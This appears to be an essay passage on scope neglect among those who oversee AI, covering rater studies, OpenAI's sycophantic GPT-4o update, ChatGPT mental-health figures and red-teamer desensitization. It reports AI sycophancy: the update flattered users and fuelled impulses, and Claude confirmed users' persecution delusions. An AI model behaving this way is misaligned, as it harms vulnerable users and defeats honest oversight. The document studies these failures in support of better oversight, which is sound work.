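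Participants' brains responded less when more people were in danger, but this numbing disappeared two seconds into each headline, when they learned whether the people had lived or died. In three brain areas that the researchers had picked in advance for their link to feeling other people's pain, the gap between the response to deaths and the response to survivals grew with the number of people. After the scan, participants also rated headlines about more people as more negative. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of concern. One of the regions that responded less to large numbers helps people take another person's perspective, and it may have been less active because there was no individual to imagine.

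The same 25 people also played a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. The average amounts for British lives show a steep fall in the value they placed on each life.

| Lives saved | Average total | Average per life | Most the limit allowed per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | £100,000 |
| 5 | about £14,900 | £2,972 | £20,000 |
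| 32 | about £23,100 | £721 | £3,125 |
| 10,812 | about £76,100 | £7.04 | £9.25 |

Most of the fall from £13,175 to £7 per life was unavoidable, because participants could spend at most £100,000. Spending £13,175 on each of 10,812 people would have taken £142 million, and the full £100,000 came to only £9.25 each. The small groups are more informative, since five lives at £13,175 each come to about £66,000, well within the limit, yet participants gave less than a quarter of that. Only two or three of the 25 participants chose the maximum for any of the three smallest groups.

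Those two or three participants still matter, because having given £100,000 for one life, they could not give more for five. They would also account for £8,000 to £12,000 of the £13,175 average. If the same people gave the maximum both times, the others raised their average from about £5,600 to £7,500 (with two at the limit) or from about £1,300 to £3,300 (with three). A proportional response would have multiplied it by five, so the amount per life fell in either case, but the size of the fall depends heavily on a couple of participants.

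The warning to participants not to spend unnecessary money may also have contributed, because a flood barrier that saves five people may cost no more than one that saves a single person. Some participants may have been guessing the project's price, as with the nets over the oil ponds. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler advise caution about the spending results until someone repeats them with a larger sample.

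Taken at face value, the scans show compassion fade for British lives, while the same people's budgets show psychophysical numbing. As the number of lives rose, the brain's response to the danger fell but total spending kept rising. The researchers suggest that other mental processes make up for some of the lost feeling when people set a budget. If so, an overseer could feel little about a large number of lives at risk and still treat it as more important than a small number.

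### Numbing survives, with an uncertain slope

Psychophysical numbing is the best supported of the three claims. The total response usually rises with the number of lives at risk, or at least does not fall, but any increase is far less than proportional. The flood budgets show this, and so do the failed replications of compassion fade, in which eight children received about as much as one child or slightly more.

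It is unclear how strong the numbing is, because many of these experiments used rating scales or capped budgets that could not record a proportional response. Someone who marks 5 out of 7 for one child cannot mark 40 for eight, and someone who offers $3 out of $5 for one child cannot offer $24 for eight. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention a study in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The exponent b was 0.32, so a war with nine times the deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day, b was 0.99. Because b changes so much with the wording, we can infer little from it about how an overseer would respond to a report on a faulty model.

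Compassion fade is doubtful. The pooled studies support it, but two replications with about 3,000 people in total found no fade when the number of victims rose from one to eight. Brain scans of 25 people are too few to settle the question. The identifiable victim effect now has almost no support as a general rule, though a particular photograph or story may still move people.

There is therefore little reason to expect overseers to care less about a fault because it harms more people. A more likely danger is that they will judge it by its share of a huge total, as the students did with the water plane. The 10,000 dangerous drug answers in the earlier example are only 0.001% of a week's conversations. On a service with a hundredth of the traffic, the same 10,000 would be 0.1%, and fixing them might well seem more worthwhile, although it would protect the same number of people.

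## Raters: scoring an AI that fails to detect people near railway tracks

People who rate an AI system may also judge a failure by its share of a total. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked volunteers to audit software meant to detect people near railway tracks. They usually deducted fewer points for missing someone if other people were in the scene. Because the volunteers were rating an AI system, this evidence is closer to AI oversight than the surveys and donation studies are. However, they were laypeople from a university's participant pool, and the software was fictional.

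### A simulated safety audit

Each of the three experiments had 33 new participants, who rated 48 sequences of ten still images. The images showed between one and fifteen people near the tracks, with red ellipses over those the AI had supposedly detected. Müller placed the ellipses by hand to control which mistakes appeared.

In a third of the sequences, the AI found everyone. In another third, it missed people who were hard to see because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The last third differed between experiments. In the first experiment, the AI missed people in plain sight. In the second, it found everyone but also wrongly marked an object, such as a safety vest. In the third, it both missed someone who was hard to see and wrongly marked an object.

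Participants first watched a video explaining that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger, such as whether someone might step onto the tracks. They then rated the AI on each image, and again on the whole sequence, by answering "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 (very poorly) to 100 (very well). They also explained their overall score in writing.

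Raters gave the AI a score of about 95 when it found everyone. In the first experiment, they gave it an average of 66 when it missed people who were hard to see and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. The hard-to-see misses were the same in all three experiments, so their average scores are easy to compare across experiments.

| Hard-to-see misses | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
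|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in 2 of 10 images | 73.4 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| Missed in 3 images | 65.6 | 61.7 | 68.4 |
| Missed in 4–9 images | 63.6 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| Missed in all 10 images | 61.3 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| 1 person present | 57.4 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| 2–4 people present | 72.6 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| 5–7 people present | 75.9 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| 8 or more present | 58.7 | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| On the tracks, within 40 m | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
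| Off the tracks, within 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Off the tracks, beyond 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

### Two bad images, then a plateau

In the first experiment, missing someone in two images lowered the AI's score by about 22 points. Missing someone in a third image lowered it by another 8, but misses in the remaining seven lowered it by only 4 more in total. The difference between missing someone in three images and missing someone in all ten was not significant in any of the experiments.

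The donors could not give more than $5, but the raters still had room to give lower scores. Their scores levelled off above 60, even though they gave other misses scores as low as 36.

One possible reason for the plateau is that raters used the score to judge whether the detector was reliable. In that case, it would be reasonable for scores to level off, because three images in which the AI overlooks someone are enough to show that a train can't depend on it, and seven more add little evidence.

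The scores for people in plain sight suggest another reason. Losing someone after finding them may look stranger than never finding them. Scores averaged 64 when the AI missed someone in two images, 45 for three images and 54 for all ten, so an AI that never found the person scored no lower than one that missed them in three images. In these sequences the AI often found a person and then lost them again, and participants complained about this in their explanations.

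Short lapses lowered raters' overall scores by more than their share of the images. In the first experiment, Müller averaged each participant's scores for the ten separate images. When the AI missed people who were hard to see, this average was 74.5, but the same participants gave the whole sequences only 66.2. When it missed people in plain sight, the gap was wider, at 69.0 against 53.9.

Raters also penalized one kind of mistake less when the AI had already made another. A false alarm alone lowered the AI's score by about 16 points in the second experiment, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only about 6 in the third. This matches the pattern Hsee and Rottenstreich predicted for valuation by feeling, with a large change from none to some and small changes after that. The same pattern would appear if raters were simply deciding whether to trust the detector, and we can't distinguish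 the two explanations from the scores alone.

### One missed person among several

In the first experiment, when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, raters gave it an average score of 57 if only one person was present, 73 if there were two to four people, and 76 if there were five to seven. They penalized the miss less when more people were present, although the missed person was in no less danger. Students similarly gave lower ratings to rescues in larger refugee camps.

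However, the students in the refugee studies judged the value of saving lives, whereas Müller's participants judged how well a detector had worked. The share of people it found is a reasonable measure of that. An AI that misses one person has failed completely if nobody else was there, but has mostly succeeded if it found five others.

Raters didn't follow the share of people detected very closely either. An AI that misses one person detects 0% of a group of one, 67% of a group of three and 83% of a group of six. A rater who scored only the share would give it 0, 67 and 83, but the actual scores were much closer together. The difference in scores between groups of two to four people and groups of five to seven was not significant.

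The score fell again when eight or more people were present. Müller points out that the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, for instance crossing the tracks, so the drop may reflect the danger rather than the number of people.

The number of images measured how long a miss lasted, and the number of people measured how many were in the scene. Neither measured how many people the AI's failure would harm, so these three experiments don't test scope neglect as the earlier ones defined it. Danger and visibility also varied from scene to scene. Because all three experiments used the same 48 sequences, their close agreement shows that new raters react similarly to these scenes, but the pattern might not hold for other scenes.

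### Someone on the tracks

The missed person's position affected the scores most. In the first experiment, participants gave the AI an average of 36 when it missed someone on the tracks close to the train and 82 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. They also mentioned position more than any other feature of the scene when they explained their scores.

Distance can't explain the whole gap, though some of it could be fair criticism of the detector, because people close to the camera are easier to see. In each of the three experiments, among people within 40 metres of the train, raters scored the AI 30 to 32 points lower for missing someone on the tracks than for missing someone beside the tracks. Comparing misses with false alarms supports the same conclusion, since off the tracks, raters scored misses lower than false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train.

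Müller concludes that participants replaced the AI's narrow task, detecting people, with the broader task of avoiding collisions. That is a problem if the audit is meant to measure only detection. But telling people that an AI cannot judge danger isn't the same as telling them to disregard danger. An overseer who cares about expected harm should penalise a miss more heavily when it is more likely to kill someone.

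Müller's participants gave scores that depended heavily on what might happen next, whereas the mock jurors' outrage did not depend on the severity of the injury. So asking raters about performance doesn't necessarily keep them from thinking about consequences, at least when they can see the danger, as these participants could see the tracks. They could not see how many trains would run the same software.

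Professional auditors might score the AI differently. Müller suggests that AI experts could pay more attention to what the system can do, and railway experts even more to danger. But Müller doubts that training would remove such influences altogether.

### Tangible harms score higher

Raters of chatbot requests seem to respond strongly to immediate danger too. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The researchers asked them to imagine that the AI gave a helpful and accurate reply. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders.

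The researchers wanted mainly borderline requests, on which people disagree. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. A program then chose 150 of these, covering a wide range of harms. Other AI models labelled each request with the harmful actions it might lead to, the effects of those actions and the human values involved. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each label raised or lowered the raters' scores when the other labels stayed the same.

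Requests scored higher when their labels concerned dangers such as harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower when they concerned psychological harm, social harm or cultural diversity and inclusion. Li and colleagues conclude that raters gave more weight to immediate, tangible risks than to abstract, institutional or psychological ones. The labels explained about 27% of the variation in scores, leaving much of it to other causes. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings.

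These results don't show that raters got their priorities wrong, because the study didn't separately measure how much harm each request would do. Helping someone injure themselves may well be worse than a typical case of psychological harm. The example at the top of the scale, child trafficking, could also have contributed to the pattern, since it is a tangible crime against children.

If raters do generally score these harms lower, it would matter most for harms that depend on scale. Damage to public trust, for instance, may consist of slight effects on very many people. Any one request that contributes to it can look nearly harmless, and a rater who scores it 15 may be right about that request. The study's labels didn't record how many people a reply could affect or how often users would send the request, so the results can't show whether raters considered either.

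### What a single score leaves out

In AI safety work, raters often give each item a single score, and developers use the scores to train models. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, analyse ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They warn that scores may not follow severity, because some people use only the ends of the scale and others cluster their answers around a few values. As one group's scores rose from 1 to 3, the chance that trained raters had judged the image unsafe did not rise consistently.

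Even perfect severity scores would not be enough to rank faults by expected harm. Suppose a rater gives one of the dangerous drug answers from the earlier example 90 out of 100 for harm and a slightly misleading answer about a household bill 10, and that both scores are exactly proportional to the harm one such answer does. Suppose too that the misleading answer appears in 1 of every 100 of the service's billion weekly conversations.

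The drug answer causes 10,000 harms a week at 90 points each, or 900,000 points. The misleading answer causes ten million harms at 10 points each, or 100 million points. By expected harm, the misleading answer is more than a hundred times as bad, but a developer who sorted faults by their scores would fix the drug answer first. Voorhoeve's theory might support that order if the harm from the misleading answer is minor enough. The developer should still know the totals, which the scores don't include, before choosing.

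The rater in this example hasn't underreacted. A rater can't tell from a single answer how often the model gives it, and could only guess if asked for a frequency. The same is true of a user who gives one ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up. The developer can estimate the frequency from usage data or further tests, so it is better placed to do the multiplication.

Raters sometimes notice signs that a fault will recur, such as a question that many people would ask or a mistake that comes from a general confusion rather than a slip. If a detector misses someone lying on the tracks, it may well miss the next person who lies there. Raters with a single slider can express this concern only by marking the item as more harmful. The developer then can't tell whether the score means the fault is severe or likely to be common.

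The scale's upper limit is another obstacle. To check that raters were paying attention to content, Li and colleagues added three plainly harmful requests, including one about destroying a skyscraper with a car bomb, and these received an average score of 92. A rater who thought a request endangering thousands of people was far worse than one endangering a single child could not show this in the score, because the trafficking example was already set at 100.

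Some researchers ask about severity and scale separately. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues do this for imagined AI harms in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). The two ratings can differ. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), people rated the risks in one scenario 3.02 out of 5 for severity but 3.62 for the number of people affected.

To test raters directly for scope neglect, researchers could show them all the same faulty answer, tell separate groups that it had reached a hundred, ten thousand or a million users, and ask how urgently the developer should fix it. Neither Müller nor Li and colleagues ran this test. Until someone does, the case that raters neglect scale rests mainly on studies of shoppers, students and donors.

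## ChatGPT's agreeable update: small faults repeated across millions of conversations

Ordinary users also rate AI outputs, and developers train models on their ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model was so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The people who approved the update were deciding on a real release to hundreds of millions of users, unlike the volunteers who audited the railway software. But this is a single case, and the evidence comes from OpenAI's own explanations and from employees who spoke to reporters.

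### From thumbs-up to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the company scores them with a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

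For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered its users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Earlier the same week, OpenAI had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

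### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's skills, personality and usefulness gave generally good results. Its safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly covered malicious use and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work.

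Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking with the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The company says no testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Some did say the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Employees gave the *New York Times* a stronger version of this warning. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too keen to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the fault as well as sensed it, which makes the decision to launch look worse.

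OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it, and four employees told the reporters that these users were more likely to come back daily. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy users because some of its experts had a subjective concern. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

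The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version was also sycophantic to some degree. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version, from March. The March version had gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose.

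Nobody knows how many people the April version harmed. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but these cases cover a much longer period than the few days in question. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard sees the update as a turning point, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. The evidence in that article is thin. Monthly views of one of his articles rose from about 100 to over 1,300, and affected users and their families emailed him, but both could reflect news coverage as much as new cases.

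### Testers noticed, but nobody could estimate

Overseers have to notice a harm, estimate how often it occurs, judge how much its size matters, and act. At least some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem, but the company had no estimate of how often it occurred. The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" didn't include a rate, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have measured one.

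OpenAI did have plenty of data on whether users liked the model, but this was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn users' approval. If the training worked by making the model flatter people, that flattery would also raise approval in the A/B test. The test was therefore much less independent of the training than it may have looked.

The approvers still gave these numbers more weight than the testers' impression, as people often do. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments in which about 23,000 participants chose between options with some features described in numbers and others not. Participants consistently gave the numbers more weight than verbal descriptions, star ratings or bar charts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making*.

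Those participants were making managerial, policy and consumer decisions. OpenAI's approvers had a further reason to trust the user trial, because the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success inside the company. An approver who wanted that rate to rise could prefer the version that raised it even without a bias toward numbers.

The launch is also easy to condemn in hindsight. Testers may have had the same feeling about earlier updates that turned out fine, and without a record of those false alarms, outsiders can't tell how much weight the feeling deserved. But the approvers could have delayed the update, without abandoning it, while someone checked a sample of its conversations for flattery. Users noticed the fault within a day or two, so it was far more common than the 1-in-100,000 drug error, and a few hundred conversations would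 probably have been enough to reveal it. Since a short delay would have done little harm, even a modest chance of a serious fault would have justified one by the standard of expected harm.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

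### When users approve of the harm

Much of the flattery was merely silly, as when the chatbot said a café for soggy cereal had potential. The more serious danger is that a chatbot occasionally helps someone lose touch with reality. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this might happen with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

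They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using AI models to read them to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for three risks: the AI distorting the user's beliefs, the user handing over moral judgments to it, and the user handing over personal decisions. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard, since grading a moderate case as severe would still pass.

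Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe risk, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one group, it gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases among them.

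A panel that read 5,000 random conversations could expect to find about four such cases. It could find problems faster by focusing on higher-risk topics. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

These conversations could distort someone's beliefs, but many of the users may not have been harmed. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and people may never return to tell a chatbot what happened next.

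The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, and those users often expressed regret. So users' ratings seem to reveal this kind of harm mainly after users have recognised it.

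Someone who suspects a conspiracy and is told that it is real has no reason to complain. Users also rate an answer before most of its consequences occur, and their ratings leave out everyone else involved, such as the partners Claude described to some users as manipulative or abusive.

Even if every user affected by a rare fault objected, the overall approval rate would hardly change. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 conversations and turns every thumbs-up in them into a thumbs-down. If those users rate as often as everyone else, approval falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. An update that made the other 999 conversations slightly more pleasant could easily offset that.

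The ratings are limited evidence. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and users may have liked something else about these conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users had found the distortion obvious and unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

Human feedback can be somewhat less misleading than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common risky answers were. Using it in training would therefore have left the fault roughly as it was, whereas thumbs-up ratings might have amplified it.

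### A million people in a small percentage

At the time of the April update, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI published its first estimates of such distress in October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the estimates can be converted into numbers of people.

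| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up counts some users more than once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* gives roughly three million users, which is about the sum of the three groups. The true total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under three million.

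The first two rows count people in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, and a good answer may have helped some of them. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often the model answered these people badly and what happened as a result.

OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less frequent, but it did not say how frequent they had been in ordinary use. If ChatGPT had been failing 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, a 65% reduction would leave 4,200 failures a week, or 42,000 if it had been failing 10%.

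The company did report that the new model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. It had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% doesn't measure the failure rate in everyday use. Failures can also be hard to identify, as the clinicians who judged the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

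The number of people in distress is also uncertain. OpenAI compares detecting them to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who need help.

If the published 0.07% were simply the share of users whom OpenAI's system flagged for psychosis or mania, detection errors could change the estimate greatly. If the system caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other users, only about 160,000 people would have shown real signs. If it flagged no one wrongly but missed half of the real cases, the number would be 1.1 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

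OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and much of the criticism was about that emphasis. Platformer wrote that the numbers might look low as percentages but were "disturbingly large in absolute terms". When the BBC raised similar criticism, OpenAI answered that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people, according to the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, made a different objection before the figures came out. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. Raicu points out that OpenAI put the improvement of 65% to 80% in the subtitle of its announcement.

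Later publications have done little to fill the gaps. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress or how often the model failed them. In June, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) still stressed how much the public, clinicians and policymakers did not know. In October, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. At about the same time, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a reported failure of the alerts meant for parents.

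### Numbing or a failure of measurement

The people at OpenAI who approved the April update had no estimate of how many users it would hurt, so the launch can't show that they were insensitive to that number. A better explanation is that the company measured user approval, which sycophancy probably increased, but didn't measure sycophancy itself, though its own staff had doubts about it.

One hint of scope neglect is that OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A subtle change to each conversation can still have a large effect across 500 million weekly users, and the company later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. However, OpenAI may only have misjudged how much the update would change each conversation, which is an error about the model rather than about scale.

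OpenAI's actions after it started counting are more informative. It worked with more than 170 clinicians, retrained the model, and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. These steps suggest that the company took the large numbers seriously, although lawsuits and bad publicity gave it other reasons to act. It may have had too few staff to act fully on its concern. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

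OpenAI's commercial aims conflicted with making ChatGPT safer. In the month the company published the figures, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman, meanwhile, announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Even leaders who fully grasped how many people 560,000 is could have made the same choices if they believed the new safeguards worked. The published figures don't show whether that belief was right, because they leave out how often the model still failed.

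## Red-teamers: whether repeated exposure to harmful material dulls judgment

Staff who read disturbing conversations all day, like the small team at OpenAI, may gradually react to them less. Red-teamers face the same risk, and they also have to provoke the disturbing answers themselves. If exposure led them to rate harmful answers as less serious, a developer could underestimate a fault that its own testers had found. Studies of red-teamers describe their work and its effects on their health, but the evidence on judgment comes almost entirely from students, survey respondents and online volunteers.

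### A red-teamer's working day

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, describe red-teaming as a cycle. The tester plays a malicious user, works out what harm such a user could do and gets the model to produce it. The tester then records the answer and how harmful it could be, and starts again. One worker interviewed for *AURA* (2024) prepared for the part by reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there.

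That study also surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or generate harmful content. Only nine were red-teamers, so the figures for them are rough. Their median exposure was 15 hours a week, while most people in the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours. Eight of the nine dealt with hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. Four also worked as moderators and labellers, so evidence about those jobs partly applies to red-teamers.

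Content moderators decide whether posted material should stay online, and may review hundreds or thousands of items a day. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller group of American moderators. In both groups, about 26% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and more than 40% had probable depression. The American moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than data labellers and technical support staff. Negative thoughts, continuing stress and avoidance also predicted worse symptoms, so exposure wasn't the only influence.

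Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries added risks because testers help create the material. They base this largely on comparisons with actors, therapists and war photographers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red-teamers themselves is still limited. But participants in an early Anthropic project felt positively about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues. The project's report, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), says they were warned, could skip upsetting transcripts and were encouraged to take breaks.

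### Distress, loss of feeling and leniency

Someone who has nightmares about an image is still reacting to it strongly, so high rates of distress don't show that people have stopped reacting to harm. One person in the *AURA* survey could no longer watch television programmes involving violence or crimes against children, while another reported feeling less empathy and compassion. An interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive.

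Loss of emotional response is better documented among people who view such material for the police. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, an investigator recalled feeling physically sick at first but "almost nothing" after a few weeks. Participants said only new kinds of content still provoked a strong reaction. This fading comes from repetition, so it differs from psychophysical numbing, which concerns the number of victims in a single case.

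But an investigator who feels nothing can still classify an image correctly. Their judgment has changed only if they would now classify the same material differently. Two of the police staff worried that their sense of right and wrong might be shifting, and a content worker told the *AURA* researchers that becoming hardened "can cloud" judgment. Neither study tested whether exposure had changed anyone's judgment, which would require comparing people's judgments of similar material after different amounts of exposure.

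### Old wrongs seem slightly milder

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) made this comparison in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. They sent 607 American adults five headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Eight of the headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated these eight and eight new ones from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100 (extremely unethical). Including day 16, they had seen each repeated headline two, four, eight or sixteen times. The researchers varied which headlines each person saw repeatedly, so differences between the stories can't explain the result.

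The new headlines averaged 80.85 and the repeated ones 79.40. This difference is statistically reliable but small (dz = 0.12, or 12% of the standard deviation of the difference across people). In Effron's 2022 laboratory experiments, ratings of similar headlines dropped 3 points (dz = 0.25) when people reread them only minutes later. In one of those experiments, ratings fell between the first and second encounter but no further by the sixth.

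The longer study found further drops, each smaller than the last. By its estimate, ratings fall by about half a point each time the number of views doubles, or 2.2 points between the first view and the sixteenth. If that trend continued, a thousand views would lower the rating by less than 6 points. No participant came close to a thousand views, but the estimate gives little reason to expect an experienced red-teamer to find atrocities acceptable.

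Participants also felt less angry about the repeated wrongdoings, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in how harshly they rated them. Repetition also made the acts seem less unusual, which accounted for a smaller part. If repetition softens judgment mainly by reducing anger, it should affect a tester who applies a written definition of harm less than one who goes by feeling. However, the researchers didn't manipulate anger directly, so they couldn't prove that its decline caused the milder ratings.

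The experiment may miss some of the effect on people who do this work full time. It compared the same people's ratings of repeated and new headlines. If two weeks of reading about corporate scandals had made participants more lenient about all corporate scandals, their ratings of the new headlines would have fallen too, and the comparison would not have shown it. Red-teamers also usually read many different answers of the same general kind, rather than one sentence sixteen times. Pillai and colleagues predict that different descriptions of one wrongdoing would have a similar effect, but they have not tested this.

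Even a small drop in perceived severity would be in the wrong direction if it occurred when a tester kept finding the same fault. A tester who gets dangerous advice from a model on ten separate attempts has learned that the failure is easy to reproduce. That should raise the tester's estimate of expected harm, at least from deliberate misuse, but by the tenth attempt the advice may seem a little less serious than it did at first.

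Repetition can also change what people believe. Participants rated the false headlines as more likely to be true if they had seen them before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) found a similar change among working moderators. In their experiment with 199 people at a moderation company, seeing false claims at work increased later belief in them (*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*). So job experience doesn't prevent repetition from affecting judgment, but believing a false claim is a different error from underrating a harmful one.

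Hate speech is closer to what red-teamers handle. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two national surveys with an experiment. In the first survey, of 1,007 adults, those who encountered hate speech more often tended to find it less offensive and to be more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. The second, of 682 Polish teenagers, linked exposure to anti-refugee speech with prejudice against refugees. The surveys can't establish whether the exposure came first, because people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common.

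The experiment avoids that problem by controlling what people read. According to International Business Times, students looked through five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge their design. But only 76 students took part, and the effect of reading five pages is weak evidence about the effect of months of paid work. Soral and colleagues' results make it plausible that exposure makes such speech seem less offensive. They don't show whether the ratings of a tester, whose job is to look for offensive speech, would also fall, or by how much.

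### When real examples grow rare

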